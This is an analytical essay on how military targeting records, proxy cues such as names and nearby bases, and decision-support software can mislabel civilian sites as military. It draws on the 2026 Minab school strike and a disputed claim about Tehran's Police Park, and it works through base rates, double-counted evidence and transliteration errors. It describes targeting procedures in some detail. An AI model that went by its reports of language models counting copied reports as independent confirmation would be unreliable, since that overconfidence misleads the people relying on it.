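# How Automated Targeting Mistakes Civilian Sites for Military Ones: Names, Locations and Old Records

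## How a building gets onto a strike list

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile struck a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) reports that satellite images show at least six precise hits inside the naval compound next door and another directly on the school. According to press accounts of a preliminary US military inquiry, the strike resulted from an old intelligence entry that still listed the school as part of the base. If those accounts are correct, the missile hit the building its planners had chosen, and the mistake was in choosing it.

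Armed forces plan many of their attacks on fixed sites from lists they prepare in advance, sometimes years ahead. An analyst adding a building to a list has to determine what it is used for, usually from far away and often from indirect evidence such as a name, a neighbouring base or an old database entry. Software now gathers and sorts much of that evidence. The question throughout is whether the building is a military objective, meaning an object that a force may lawfully attack because it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage.

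Misclassification means giving a site the wrong status. Planners believe that a school is a barracks, aim at the school and hit it. In a location error, they choose a real arms depot as the target, but the coordinates in their file are those of the clinic across the street. Collateral damage requires no mistake about the target. The bomb hits the depot, and the blast kills people in the flats beside it. A smaller warhead can reduce collateral damage and a new measurement can correct a location error, but neither helps if the planners are wrong about what the building is.

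### The target record

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), a 230-page manual from the senior US military staff to which Aftergood (2016) drew attention, is a detailed public account of how the United States builds its strike lists. The Pentagon revised its doctrine in April 2026, and the current version is not public, but Bloomberg's reporters reviewed it. Their account in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, agrees with the older manual on the points that matter most here: the same database is authoritative, a key accuracy check is optional, and the commander decides.

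The manual includes a sample file on an invented site, the South Communications Relay Center in "Country X". The file begins with a target record, the database entry for the site, under the identifier 0431XX1234 XX001. The first part is the "basic encyclopedia" number, or BE number, which identifies an installation, a group of related facilities that normally stand next to each other. The suffix identifies one facility within the installation. Only an individual facility can go forward as a target.

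The record also holds coordinates for the centre of the facility, which analysts take from imagery, and a function code. This code is a short category number for the facility's primary purpose, in this case a communications relay. The code matters because the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) define a target as something that "performs a function for the adversary". A building with a military function code already meets the core of that definition on paper.

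The function code cannot record an analyst's doubts. The written description of the relay centre mentions a "possible" television rebroadcast station and a "probable" radio site, while the function field holds only a single number. Each written remark does have a confidence rating, but the analyst has to select it by hand. Otherwise, the system enters "Truth Cannot Be Judged".

The specimen also gives conflicting locations for the facility, which is 37 kilometres west-northwest of Main City in one remark and 32.7 kilometres north-northeast of it in another. The example is invented, so the error hurt nobody, and it presumably came from careless pasting. But it went uncorrected in the model file of a manual about accuracy.

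The "responsible producer", an intelligence organisation with authority over part of the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), writes the identifier, coordinates and code in that part. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) manages MIDB. A targeting analyst elsewhere who notices an error in the controlled part of MIDB cannot correct it directly and has to send the responsible producer a change request. A newer system called MARS is meant to replace MIDB, and the two now run side by side.

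### From record to strike

US doctrine divides targeting into a cycle of six phases. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, lists them as the commander's objectives, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment. Most of the work of identifying a building happens during target development.

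Any combatant command (one of the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a specialised field), armed service or supporting agency can nominate the relay centre. Analysts then fill out the file. They describe the site so that nobody confuses it with its neighbours, explain what it does for the enemy, name its critical parts and list their sources. They also predict the effect of its loss. In the specimen, they predict a 15 per cent cut in Country X's early-warning capability and a recovery time of three to six weeks. Once the file passes an independent quality check, the site becomes a "candidate target".

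The next step may be target vetting, a review of whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. The command requests it from four agencies: the CIA, the DIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery and mapping, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles intercepted signals. Each agency votes, within its own field, on whether the site performs its recorded function for the named adversary. Each can concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain.

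In the fictional example of the relay centre, the CIA and the DIA concur and the NSA abstains. The NGA also concurs, but it asks the command to change a label on an almost four-year-old graphic from "Unidentified Area" to "Recreation Area", and to count the area among the places that a strike might harm. Although this correction is useful, the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not make vetting compulsory. They strongly advise commanders against skipping it, especially for targets in urban areas and for "dual-use" sites, which serve both civilians and the enemy. Vetting capacity is limited. The normal allowance is ten working days for a batch of about twenty candidate targets, and 48 hours for an urgent request.

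Every candidate, vetted or not, goes through validation. A legal adviser advises on whether an attack would comply with the law of war, and a designated authority, typically a senior officer, decides. The official term changes from "candidate target" to "target" only at this point. In the specimen, a fictional Rear Admiral Smith validates the relay centre and puts it on the restricted target list, so nobody may strike it without first consulting the CIA.

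A target's first validation covers planning only. Before an operation, staff nominate targets from the approved lists, then combine and rank the nominations. The chosen targets need a second validation for engagement. The joint force commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, approves the final list. Meanwhile, specialists match a weapon to each target, choose the exact aimpoint and estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby.

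After the strike, analysts assess the damage to the target, the collateral damage and the munition's performance, the three parts of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2019). Their findings can lead to a recommendation to attack again. The 2016 manual warns that poor target development skews the damage assessment. An analyst who wrongly believes that the rubble was a barracks, for instance, will record a destroyed barracks.

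A building acquires its military status in two stages. First, the responsible producer makes a factual claim about the building's use by assigning it a function code, possibly long before anyone plans an attack, and the command's analysts add detail. The validation authority then makes the status official. The choice of weapon, the aimpoint and the mission plan all depend on that label. The legal advice largely does too. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's outdated classification would not have exposed the error at Minab. The estimate of civilian harm has the same weakness, since an officer who takes a building for an empty military store will expect few civilian deaths.

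Commands must update the intelligence on their targets by a date they set themselves, and a target that passes the date should come off the list until it has been vetted and validated again. General Alexus Grynkewich, who heads US European Command, told Congress in March 2026 that staff regularly review images to refresh their understanding of a target, according to The Independent. Such a review can catch a change of use if someone looks for one. But the check can be narrow, because when a command asks others to do the detailed work on a target, the manual requires its request to state only that each facility "is still present/has been verified". A former barracks would still count as present after becoming a school.

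### The no-strike list

A separate no-strike list is supposed to protect sites such as schools and hospitals, which forces may not attack unless the sites' status formally changes. The restricted target list, by contrast, contains valid military targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions. A site can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, for instance by stationing anti-aircraft guns at a hospital. A candidate target that fails validation can also be added to the no-strike list.

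The Joint Chiefs of Staff had a dedicated no-strike policy by June 2007 and later merged it with the rules for estimating collateral damage. NATO has its own list. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, designates the protected entities, some of them for political reasons. Germany therefore entered a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016) to make clear that an attack on a listed entity does not always break the law.

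The DIA manages the database that stores the American no-strike list. The 2016 manual makes the targeting branches of the combatant commands responsible for reviewing and updating target lists. It groups the no-strike list with these "for ease of use", which suggests that the commands also do most of its upkeep. Analysts who find a protected facility near a proposed target should nominate it for its own record within 30 days of vetting. The relay centre's file contains two such entries, both for a mosque, one 432 feet northwest of the target and the other 600 feet to the southeast.

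By design, the no-strike list has no individual records for some protected places, such as residential areas. A more troubling problem is that protection depends on the same function code that makes a building a target. The manual allows even an inactive record to stay on the no-strike list if its category code is a protected one. A school with a naval code would apparently not appear there unless somebody had entered it separately under its real function. A planner who then compared the target list with the no-strike list would find no conflict.

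### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System is the US military's flagship decision-support system for targeting. Such systems gather data and propose or rank targets or options, while people keep the formal decision. It came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 data sources in 2024. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes that count to the journalist Katrina Manson. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly.

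Users work from a single map that combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, which were once kept in separate systems. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live footage. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

CSIS holds that this speeds up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. Its evidence is about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about twenty people matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than two thousand. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. In a sworn declaration, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, put the total at 2,000 distinct targets within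 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration was authentic. None of these figures shows how many labels were right.

The agencies used to vet about twenty candidates in a batch, so a thousand targets would need fifty batches. They could have managed that over the years before the war, but vetting late additions would have been much harder. Commands reportedly added hundreds of new locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war.

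"AI targeting" loosely refers to at least four kinds of software, each of which can present the wrong building to a commander in a different way.

- A database query involves no AI in any interesting sense. A planner asks for every airfield north of a certain latitude, and the software returns the matching records. If a record has the wrong function code, the query will return the wrong building every time.
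- Object detection works on images. A model trained on labelled examples finds vehicles, people or structures and draws a box around them. It can confuse one object with another, and the shape of a roof tells it little about who uses the rooms below.
- A scoring model turns a set of features into a number and sorts the candidates by it. Maven's ranking of strike options appears to be of this general type, but it ranks aircraft and weapons for a target that somebody has already selected. Scoring buildings or people for their likely military ties would be a far more consequential use, and CSIS describes no such function in Maven.
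- Language models work mainly on text. In Maven they answer questions in ordinary English, digest documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude has done this work, although a dispute between the company and the Pentagon has put its future there in doubt. A model that summarises a file with a wrong label in it will probably produce a clearer document that is wrong in the same place.

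Officials tend to answer worries about all four by saying that humans remain in control. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the sequence of finding and striking a target and AI that controls it. That distinction affects who gives the order more than it protects against a false label, because a conscientious officer can approve a strike based on a file that a query, a detector or another person filled in wrongly. It remains unsettled whether any of this software contributed to the Minab strike.

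### Names, locations and old records as evidence

Analysts seldom have direct evidence of what goes on inside a building today, so they rely on proxy cues, which are indirect signs of military use. Most of these cues come from the building's name, location or history. The name may be the word on the map or the title of the organisation that runs the site. Location cues are a neighbouring base, a shared perimeter wall, or an address that matches a suspect's. History is what the building used to be, which analysts often learn from an old record that nobody has revised.

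People relied on names, locations and old records long before software did. In the relay centre's file, the site's name comes from a government gazetteer, a directory that links place names to coordinates and place types. The statement that the station "probably" draws on the regional grid is an inference from location, since the nearest documented transformer station is about three kilometres away. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often still depends on manual input. When the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, it had reportedly relied on an outdated map.

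Analysts keep using such cues because they are quick to use and often correct. Most buildings inside the fence of a naval base belong to the navy, so an analyst with several hundred records to get through will usually be right to assume that a building there does.

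## How much a name or a nearby base can prove

The base rate is the share of all sites of a given kind that are military, before anyone considers a cue such as a name or a nearby base. It is high inside the fence of a naval base but very low when an analyst searches a whole city for names containing "navy", because nearly everything in a city is civilian. A cue can only shift this starting probability, by an amount that can be calculated.

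Some indirect signs of a lawful target are very strong. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes "legally determinative" features, which make someone or something a lawful target, from proxy features, which merely tend to accompany them. A uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets by virtue of belonging to the enemy's forces, whatever they wear. But in a conventional war between states that enforce the wearing of uniforms, wearing one coincides so closely with belonging to those forces that Wolf thinks an attacker can practically ignore the remaining doubt. No comparable rule governs what people call a building or what they put next to a barracks.

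### One cue

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is simplest when written with odds. A probability of 75 per cent is odds of 3 to 1.

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the number of times more common the cue is at military sites than at civilian ones. A ratio of 1 means that the cue is useless, and a ratio below 1 counts against military use. In symbols, with M for "the site is military" and C for "the site shows the cue":

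P(M | C) / P(not M | C) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(C | M) / P(C | not M)]

A hypothetical city has 200,000 mapped sites, including 400 police facilities, which an attacking force treats as military objectives. (Whether it lawfully may is a separate question.) The word "police" appears in the names of 90 per cent of the police facilities and 0.1 per cent of the other sites.

| | Police facilities | Other places | Total |
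|---|---|---|---|
| "Police" in the name | 360 | about 200 | about 560 |
| No "police" in the name | 40 | about 199,400 | about 199,440 |
| Total | 400 | 199,600 | 200,000 |

Before anyone looks at the name, the odds that a site is a police facility are 1 to 499. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 0.1, or 900, which is very high for a single word. It raises the odds to about 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64 per cent, so 36 per cent of the hits are wrong. These might include a clinic run by a police charity or a public park (Tehran has one called Police Park).

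The 90 per cent is the chance that a police facility has the word in its name. It is easily mistaken for the figure the analyst needs, which is the chance that a place with the word in its name is a police facility.

The search is also 99.88 per cent accurate. It misses 40 police facilities and wrongly flags about 200 other places, so it gets about 240 of the 200,000 sites wrong. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.8 per cent accurate. Both figures are high mainly because the city has so many civilian sites that are easy to get right, and neither helps a commander looking at a list of 560 hits.

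"False positive rate" is ambiguous for the same reason. People use it both for the share of non-targets that a method flags and for the share of flagged places that are wrong. The 200 wrong hits are 0.1 per cent of the city's other places but 36 per cent of the flagged ones. Wolf at one point defines the rate in the first sense, but his worked examples use the second, such as two wrong targets in ten flagged. A commander who heard "0.1 per cent" and took it for the share of flagged places that are wrong would underestimate that share more than three hundredfold.

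The likelihood ratio itself can change from place to place. Wolf imagines software trained where the targets mostly belong to one ethnic group and the civilians to another. The software may learn to use ethnicity as a cue. In a region where the civilians also belong to the first group, ethnicity would not distinguish targets from civilians, but the software would still give it the same weight.

### A second cue, or the first one again

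Suppose half of the invented city's police facilities stand next to a known barracks, and 5 per cent of all other places do. A nearby barracks therefore has a likelihood ratio of 10. On its own this cue proves very little, because it picks out 200 police facilities and almost 10,000 other places, so it is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

A nearby barracks can prove much more when combined with the name. If the two cues are independent, 180 of the 360 police facilities with the word in their names also stand next to a barracks, compared with only 10 of the 200 wrong hits. Requiring both cues therefore raises the odds from 1.8 to 1 to about 18 to 1, and confidence from 64 to 95 per cent.

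The two cues are independent if police facilities with "police" in their names are no more likely than other police facilities to stand next to a barracks, and the same holds among all other places. Copying is the most obvious way for this to fail. Suppose the second cue is instead an entry in another database that lists the site as a "security facility". The analyst gives the entry a likelihood ratio of 10, unaware that the compilers filled the database by searching for "police" in the names. All 560 hits therefore have the entry, including the 200 wrong ones. Because the entry rules out none of them, the analyst's confidence should stay at 64 per cent, but it rises to 95 per cent.

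Cues can also overlap without any copying. A clinic for police families may have "police" in its name and stand next to a barracks because it serves the families who live there. If half of the 200 wrong hits are like this, the barracks test keeps 180 police facilities and 100 others, and confidence is still 64 per cent. The second observation adds nothing, even though both are true and different people may have made them.

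The effect grows with the number of cues. Wolf describes a "composite" proxy, a set of weak features that together point strongly to one answer. In his invented example, a person who shows all ten features is a target with 90 per cent probability. Ten independent cues that each double the odds multiply them by 1,024, which in the invented city would raise the probability that a site is military from 0.2 to 67 per cent. But if all ten come from one original observation, they double the odds only once, and the probability rises only to 0.4 per cent.

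Most real cases fall somewhere in between. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard result for measurements whose errors follow a bell curve with a common spread. If the errors in every pair of reports have correlation ρ, then k reports are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth less than two.

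Fused data, which software has combined from many collections, can easily contain this kind of repetition. A mapping company may copy a name from a gazetteer, a database may take its category from the company's map, and a language model may summarise both in new wording. The analyst then sees several sources that agree, although all of them depend on one name. CSIS's count of 179 data sources for Maven doesn't show how many are independent of one another. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, describes an outdated record that passed through the whole targeting process, and every later document that relied on it would have appeared to confirm it.

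Sensor engineers call this fault "data incest". *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) uses the term for information that returns to a network by another route and is counted twice, which produces overconfidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, measured the effect using AI-written reports on synthetic documents. The range given by a method that assumed the reports were independent contained the true value 94 per cent of the time with one report, but only 26 per cent of the time with 32 reports on the same piece of evidence.

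Bara also proves that no method can in general tell copies from independent confirmation from the reports alone. Two analysts who visit a site separately may write nearly the same sentence, and one visit can produce two reports that look quite different. Software therefore needs a record of where each report came from.

Language models vary in how well they use such a record. Shao and colleagues told several models exactly how far the reports in front of them depended on one another. Claude Haiku 5.5 still gave three pure copies the weight of about 2.9 independent reports, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the exact answers. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested older models on false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21 per cent of the claims after one news report and 90 per cent after three reprints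 of it. A note that the reprints were all one wire story made no significant difference to phi4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when given the note. In medicine, *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models that can recognise two reports of the same trial may still count the second as independent support.

None of these experiments used target files, so they can't show how often the fault occurs in targeting. They suggest that the better models can handle dependence when it is stated explicitly. The harder problem is that a file may not show that a label was copied, and software that looks for similar text won't reliably detect the copying. The duplicate detector that Metales and colleagues used caught 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints but none of the copies that language models had reworded. Extra reviewers who all read the same file add little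 for the same reason. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), the same may be true of extra AI agents that share a document collection or a tool.

### A thousand labels

If 1 per cent of the labels on a list of 1,000 targets are wrong, the list contains about ten civilian sites, or about a hundred if 10 per cent are wrong. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, and nobody has published the error rate.

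A 1 per cent error rate would be impressive for an analyst working from indirect evidence, but a list of a thousand targets would still almost certainly contain at least one error. For an even chance that the list has no wrong labels, each label could have no more than about a 1 in 1,400 chance of being wrong, assuming that the errors are unrelated.

The number of wrong labels is also a poor guide to the number of deaths, because a mislabeled building may be an empty shed or a full classroom. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports at least 42 deaths in a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, 10 in a 2021 strike on misidentified people there, and at least 175 at the Minab school.

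### Scores and thresholds

Software often presents its conclusion about a site as a score. A score of 90 can be read as a 90 per cent probability only if the system is calibrated, which means that about 90 of every 100 sites with that score are military. An uncalibrated score may still rank the sites usefully, but a commander can't tell from it how many of the top-ranked sites are not military.

Reports about Lavender, a system that Israel allegedly used to rate people in Gaza from 1 to 100, show how easily resemblance can be confused with probability. The factual basis of those reports is disputed, and Wolf uses them only as an illustration. He first reads the rating as the probability that a person belongs to an armed group, but later suggests that a rating of 100 may have meant that the person showed every feature on the list. In that case, the rating would measure resemblance, and converting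 it into a probability would require checking it against people whose status was already known.

Calibration can also fail when a system moves to a new city. Suppose a second invented city also has 200,000 sites, but only 40 police facilities. The same name search would find 36 of them and about 200 other places, so only 15 per cent of the hits would be right. A program that still gave each hit the first city's 64 per cent chance of being right would be badly overconfident, even though the word "police" was as informative as before.

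The decision to strike depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on a calibrated probability that the site is military. If C is the harm of striking a civilian site and B is the loss from leaving a real target alone, a strike does more good than harm on average only when that probability is above C / (C + B). The threshold is 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad, 90 per cent if the wrong strike is nine times worse, and 99 per cent if it is 99 times worse. In the first invented city, the name alone would not reach the 90 per cent threshold. The name and an independent barracks cue would pass it, but reaching 99 per cent would require a third independent cue with a likelihood ratio of at least 5.5.

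This is a simplification, not a legal test. There is no agreed figure for C, and the simplification leaves out the option of looking again, which is often a good one when the target is a building, since it will not move.

An army that sets a higher threshold will miss more real targets. In another of Wolf's invented examples, a person who shows every feature of a composite proxy has a 99 per cent chance of being a target, but only half of the real targets show every feature. An army that requires a full match will miss the other half. If it accepts a 90 per cent match, it will find more of them but also flag more civilians.

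### What weak cues are good for

The best argument for proxy cues is that they save so much work. At ten minutes a site, checking all 200,000 places in the invented city would take more than 33,000 hours. Checking the 560 with "police" in their names would take about 93 hours, and those 560 include nine-tenths of the police facilities. An intelligence service that refused to use names would waste most of its analysts' time, and it might well miss more real targets without protecting anyone. Wolf also sees no intrinsic reason why a method that uses software must produce more false positives than one that relies on humans alone.

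A second look can require very little evidence, because a mistake wastes only a few minutes or a satellite pass. Even the barracks cue, which is wrong 98 times in 100 on its own, might be enough. Defense One (2024) makes a similar distinction about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. They do well where false positives do little harm, such as in listing people to market a product to, but when a military uses them to look for targets, a false positive could lead to an innocent person's death.

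The mistake is to treat a lead as a finding, and an ordinary database makes that easy. The function code in a US target record has no room for a probability or its source, such as "64 per cent, from the name". Once an analyst has entered the code for a police station, a colleague who opens the record a year later won't see that it was uncertain, and may count the code as separate evidence even though it was based on the name.

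## Names read as evidence of military use

Tehran has a large public park named Park-e Polis, or Police Park. In March 2026 a commentator claimed that Israel had bombed it because software mistook it for a police site. The evidence for this claim is thin, but the park is a good example because it is easy to follow each step by which its name could lead software to mark it as a target.

### From a name to a label

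An intercepted message in Persian might mention پارک پلیس (Park-e Polis, or "Police Park"). The software first has to find the name in the text, without the capital letters that help in English, because Persian has none. The "-e" is a sound that links the two nouns, and Persian writers usually leave it out, so the message contains only "park" and "police" side by side. If the software keeps only the second word, it drops the one that shows the place is a park. A word-for-word translation is hardly better, because it produces "park police", the American term for the force that patrols some federal parks.

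Next, the software reduces different spellings to one form. The Persian letters for k and y look much like two Arabic letters, but computers store them under different codes, and people often type the Arabic ones. Park-e Polis contains both letters, so the same name in two files can look right on the screen and still fail to match. Spellings also vary in the Latin alphabet, because written Persian normally omits short vowels. The word for police is written p-l-y-s, which one writer may convert to "Polis" and another to "Pelis". An English speaker may put "Police".

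The software then searches a gazetteer for the cleaned-up name. An exact search would miss many variants, so programs commonly allow some difference, for instance by counting the single-letter changes that turn one word into another. "Polis" is two changes away from both "Police" and "Paris". A search loose enough to find the English spelling will therefore also return unrelated words, which the software has to rule out using other evidence, such as the rest of the name or the city.

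No spelling rule can help if the gazetteer lists the park under a different name. The park used to be called Bagh-e Anari, the Pomegranate Garden, and got its present name as part of an effort to improve its image, because it had attracted drug users. Some Iranians also call it a *bustan*, another Persian word for a park. If the gazetteer lists only the Pomegranate Garden, the correct result is "no match", but a program that always returns its best guess might return a police station.

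Each gazetteer entry also has a place type. GeoNames, a large free gazetteer, uses the code PRK for a park and PP for a police post. Software that labels the park a police site must therefore have matched the wrong entry or ignored the type. A crude keyword rule that classifies every place with "polis" in its name as a police site would ignore the type.

A language model is less crude because it takes both words into account, and it would probably identify Park-e Polis as a park if asked what it was. It might do worse if asked for a list of "government-related sites", because the name does suggest a connection with the state. Either answer would be a guess based on how people usually name things. The model has no information about what happens at the place today unless someone supplies it.

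The coordinates come from the gazetteer too, and most gazetteers store a single point for each place. In *Police Park*, a page on a birdwatching site, Daneshvar describes a park that a highway splits in two and allows at least one or two hours for the northern part alone. One published position for the park has five decimal places, which implies an accuracy of about a metre. Such a point is good enough for placing a label on a map, but it doesn't show where the park ends or which buildings stand in it.

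Finally, the software passes its result to a database or another program. The result may include only a category and a pair of coordinates, and omit the original words, the rejected candidates and the quality of the match. Park-e Polis would then be recorded as a police facility with exact coordinates.

### How often the matching fails

The usual standard for measuring the accuracy of place-name matching is far too loose for targeting. Researchers commonly count an answer as correct if it lies within 161 kilometres (100 miles) of the true place. That is reasonable for working out which Springfield a newspaper article is about. Around central Tehran, however, a circle of that radius covers more than 80,000 square kilometres and includes the city of Qom, so software that placed Park-e Polis in Qom would be marked correct. The standard test collections also consist largely of English news stories,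 and most of the names in them are of towns, regions and countries. A high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence of how well the software would handle Persian names for parks and police posts.

Armed forces don't publish error rates for their own name matching, but even a low error rate at each step could produce many errors overall. Suppose the software finds a name, normalises it, matches it, assigns it a type and attaches coordinates, and that each of these five steps is correct 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others. About 96 of every 1,000 names would then have at least one error.

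Most of those 96 errors would probably do no harm. A failed match produces no target, and a café mislabeled as a bakery is still civilian. The errors that matter label a civilian place as military, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show how many of those there are. A useful test would take real places whose function somebody has checked, include plenty with misleading names, and count how many of the civilian ones the software labels military. The places would have to come from the city where the army meant to use the software, with their names in the script used there. For a language model, the testers would also need to compare its answers from the name alone with its answers from the name plus a map or photograph, because otherwise the model can seem better at reading names than it is.

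### Misleading names

Police Park is not run by the police, according to public descriptions of it. Tehran also has a Basij Park, which shares its name with a volunteer militia under the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a powerful force separate from Iran's regular army. *UAV event in Iran, Islamic Republic of on Mon 6th April 2026* (2026), an entry from METIS, a service that collates reports of conflict, records an Israeli strike on unspecified targets near Basij Park. Nobody has claimed that the name was the reason for the strike, and the entry probably mentions the park only as a landmark. But a program that searched the entry for "Basij" could easily count the park as a militia site.

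Some places keep a name from their former use. The Saatchi Gallery in London gives its address as Duke of York's HQ, on the King's Road. The building was once an army headquarters and now houses contemporary art. Because the name is current and official, a targeting system could still mistake it for evidence of military use even if its gazetteer were up to date.

Several places can also share a name. On 2 March 2026, strikes hit two "diplomatic police" sites in Tehran. One was on Qarni Street near Ferdowsi Square, according to Iranian media reports collected by Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm. The other was the Diplomatic Police Command at the corner of Motahhari and Turkmenistan Streets, which Airwars (2026) lists separately. Confusing the two could have led an analyst to attach one building's coordinates to intelligence about the other, or to record the wrong one as destroyed.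 It wouldn't in itself have made a civilian building a target, because both were police sites.

The risk is greater when military and civilian places share a name. FDD's Long War Journal (2026) lists a strike on the Imam Hussein Basij base near Karaj, and METIS's *Missile event in Tehran* (2026) reports another on Imam Hussein University, which has ties to the IRGC. Imam Hussein is one of the most revered figures in Shia Islam, and Tehran also has a hospital and a busy square named after him.

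Transliteration can produce different spellings of the same name. Amnesty International (2026) describes deadly air strikes on police stations in "Niloufar" and another part of Tehran, while Middle East Eye's *Schools, hospitals, playgrounds* lists at least 20 people killed at "Niloofar" Square. A program that requires an exact match would treat these as two places and might fail to connect a report of crowded cafés with a target file on the police station.

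Transliteration can also make unrelated names match. The full name of Qarni Street begins with a general's rank, which Airwars spells "Sepahbad". The first five letters are the same as *sepah*, the word Iranians use for the IRGC, so a search for "sepah" in Latin letters would pick up the street and every address on it. The same search in Persian script would miss them, because the rank lacks one of the letters in *sepah*.

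*Sepah* is ambiguous even when software spells it correctly, because it is both an ordinary word for an army or corps and the everyday name of the IRGC. Airwars (2026) records an alleged Israeli or US strike on 1 March on a site whose Persian name means the IRGC's selection centre, and there the word did refer to the force. The word also appears in the name of Bank Sepah, which began with army pension money in the 1920s and has branches all over Iran. Tehran also has a Sepah Square, which the newspaper Shargh Daily (2026) listed on 2 March among the areas that missiles had hit. Middle East Eye mentions damaged homes around it. Neither report identifies the intended target, and there is no evidence that anybody chose the square for its name.

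Better matching software would fix the errors with "Niloufar" and "Sepahbad", which are faults in handling text, but not those with the Duke of York's HQ or Police Park. Even if the software matched both of those names to exactly the right place, the name would still be a bad guide to what people do there.

### The claim about Police Park

On 5 March 2026, Trita Parsi posted on X that Israel had bombed Police Park, which he said "has nothing to do with the police". Parsi is executive vice president of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for less US military intervention abroad. He wrote that "it appears AI identified it as a target" because Israel was bombing all government-related buildings, and that nobody in Israel had bothered to check. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive American news site, quoted his comments.

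Parsi wrote that AI "appears" to have selected the park, but he stated as fact that Israel had bombed it and that no one had checked. The quoted post contains no evidence about how Israel chose its targets, and he doesn't claim to have seen any. He inferred his explanation from the park's name and the pattern of other strikes.

Common Dreams does not report checking whether a bomb hit the park. Middle East Eye included the strike in its list of damaged civilian sites based only on Parsi's word, with no known casualties. It filed the entry under "Children's park", although its quotation from him does not mention children. His post had an image or video attached, but neither article describes it. Asia Times later reprinted the Common Dreams article, and a blog republished it on 8 March as *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026). Neither reprint adds evidence beyond Parsi's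 post.

A strike on the park is plausible because the park is in District 4, in the north-east of the city, and bombs were falling in that area at the time. FDD's Long War Journal describes a video of a destroyed IRGC safehouse in the Tehranpars neighbourhood on 3 March. On 5 March Iran's Tasnim news agency named Tehranpars among the areas hit overnight, according to Dawn's *Areas of Tehran attacked by warplanes, Iranian media says* (2026). These reports make a strike on the park more likely but don't confirm it. Daneshvar's birdwatching page, last updated on 29 March, still recommends the park and mentions no damage. This is only weak evidence against a strike, since the update may have concerned something else.

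A strike on a different Iranian park is better documented. In New Lines Magazine's *An Airstrike Hit an Iranian Emergency Medical Base in Shiraz, Killing 20*, Tabrizy and Osieck investigated the destruction of an emergency medical base in Zibashahr Park, Shiraz. They compared satellite images from 27 February and 6 March, found at least three destroyed buildings, and matched them with a video from the ground, but they couldn't establish why the attacker had chosen the base. Adil Haque, an expert on the law of armed conflict, told them that the only identifiable military target nearby had not been struck. Nobody appears to have published a similar reconstruction for Police Park, so the public evidence doesn't yet establish what was hit there or why.

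There was a police building somewhere in the area. METIS reports that on 10 March Israeli forces attacked a traffic police building on the Bagheri Highway in Tehranpars, killing at least nine people. This was five days after Parsi's post, so it can't be the strike he described, but the building was presumably there on 5 March too. According to Daneshvar, the nearest metro station to the park is Shahid Bagheri. The shared name suggests that the building and the park may be close together, but this inference needs checking on a map, and no published source gives the distance. METIS attributes the attack to Israel partly by inference from location, because Israeli strikes were concentrated in western and central Iran.

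Israel doesn't seem to have said anything about the park. A military statement about a large strike on 4 March, reproduced in Israel National News' *IDF hits Iranian security command compound*, lists seven headquarters in a compound in eastern Tehran but doesn't mention a park. Israel has been open about its interest in the police in general. In a statement on earlier strikes, the IDF (2025) described Iran's internal security bodies as part of the government's "military apparatus". Al Jazeera's *Why have the US and Israel bombed more than 75 Iranian police* (2026) verified strikes on at least 75 internal security facilities. A planner working through many police sites would have had a reason to search for the word "police".

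### What else could explain it

If something did hit the park, Parsi's explanation has several rivals.

- A person made the mistake. An analyst with a long list of police sites could misread "Police Park" on a map without any help from software. The damage would look exactly the same, and only the target file, with a record of who or what had created the entry, could distinguish the two.
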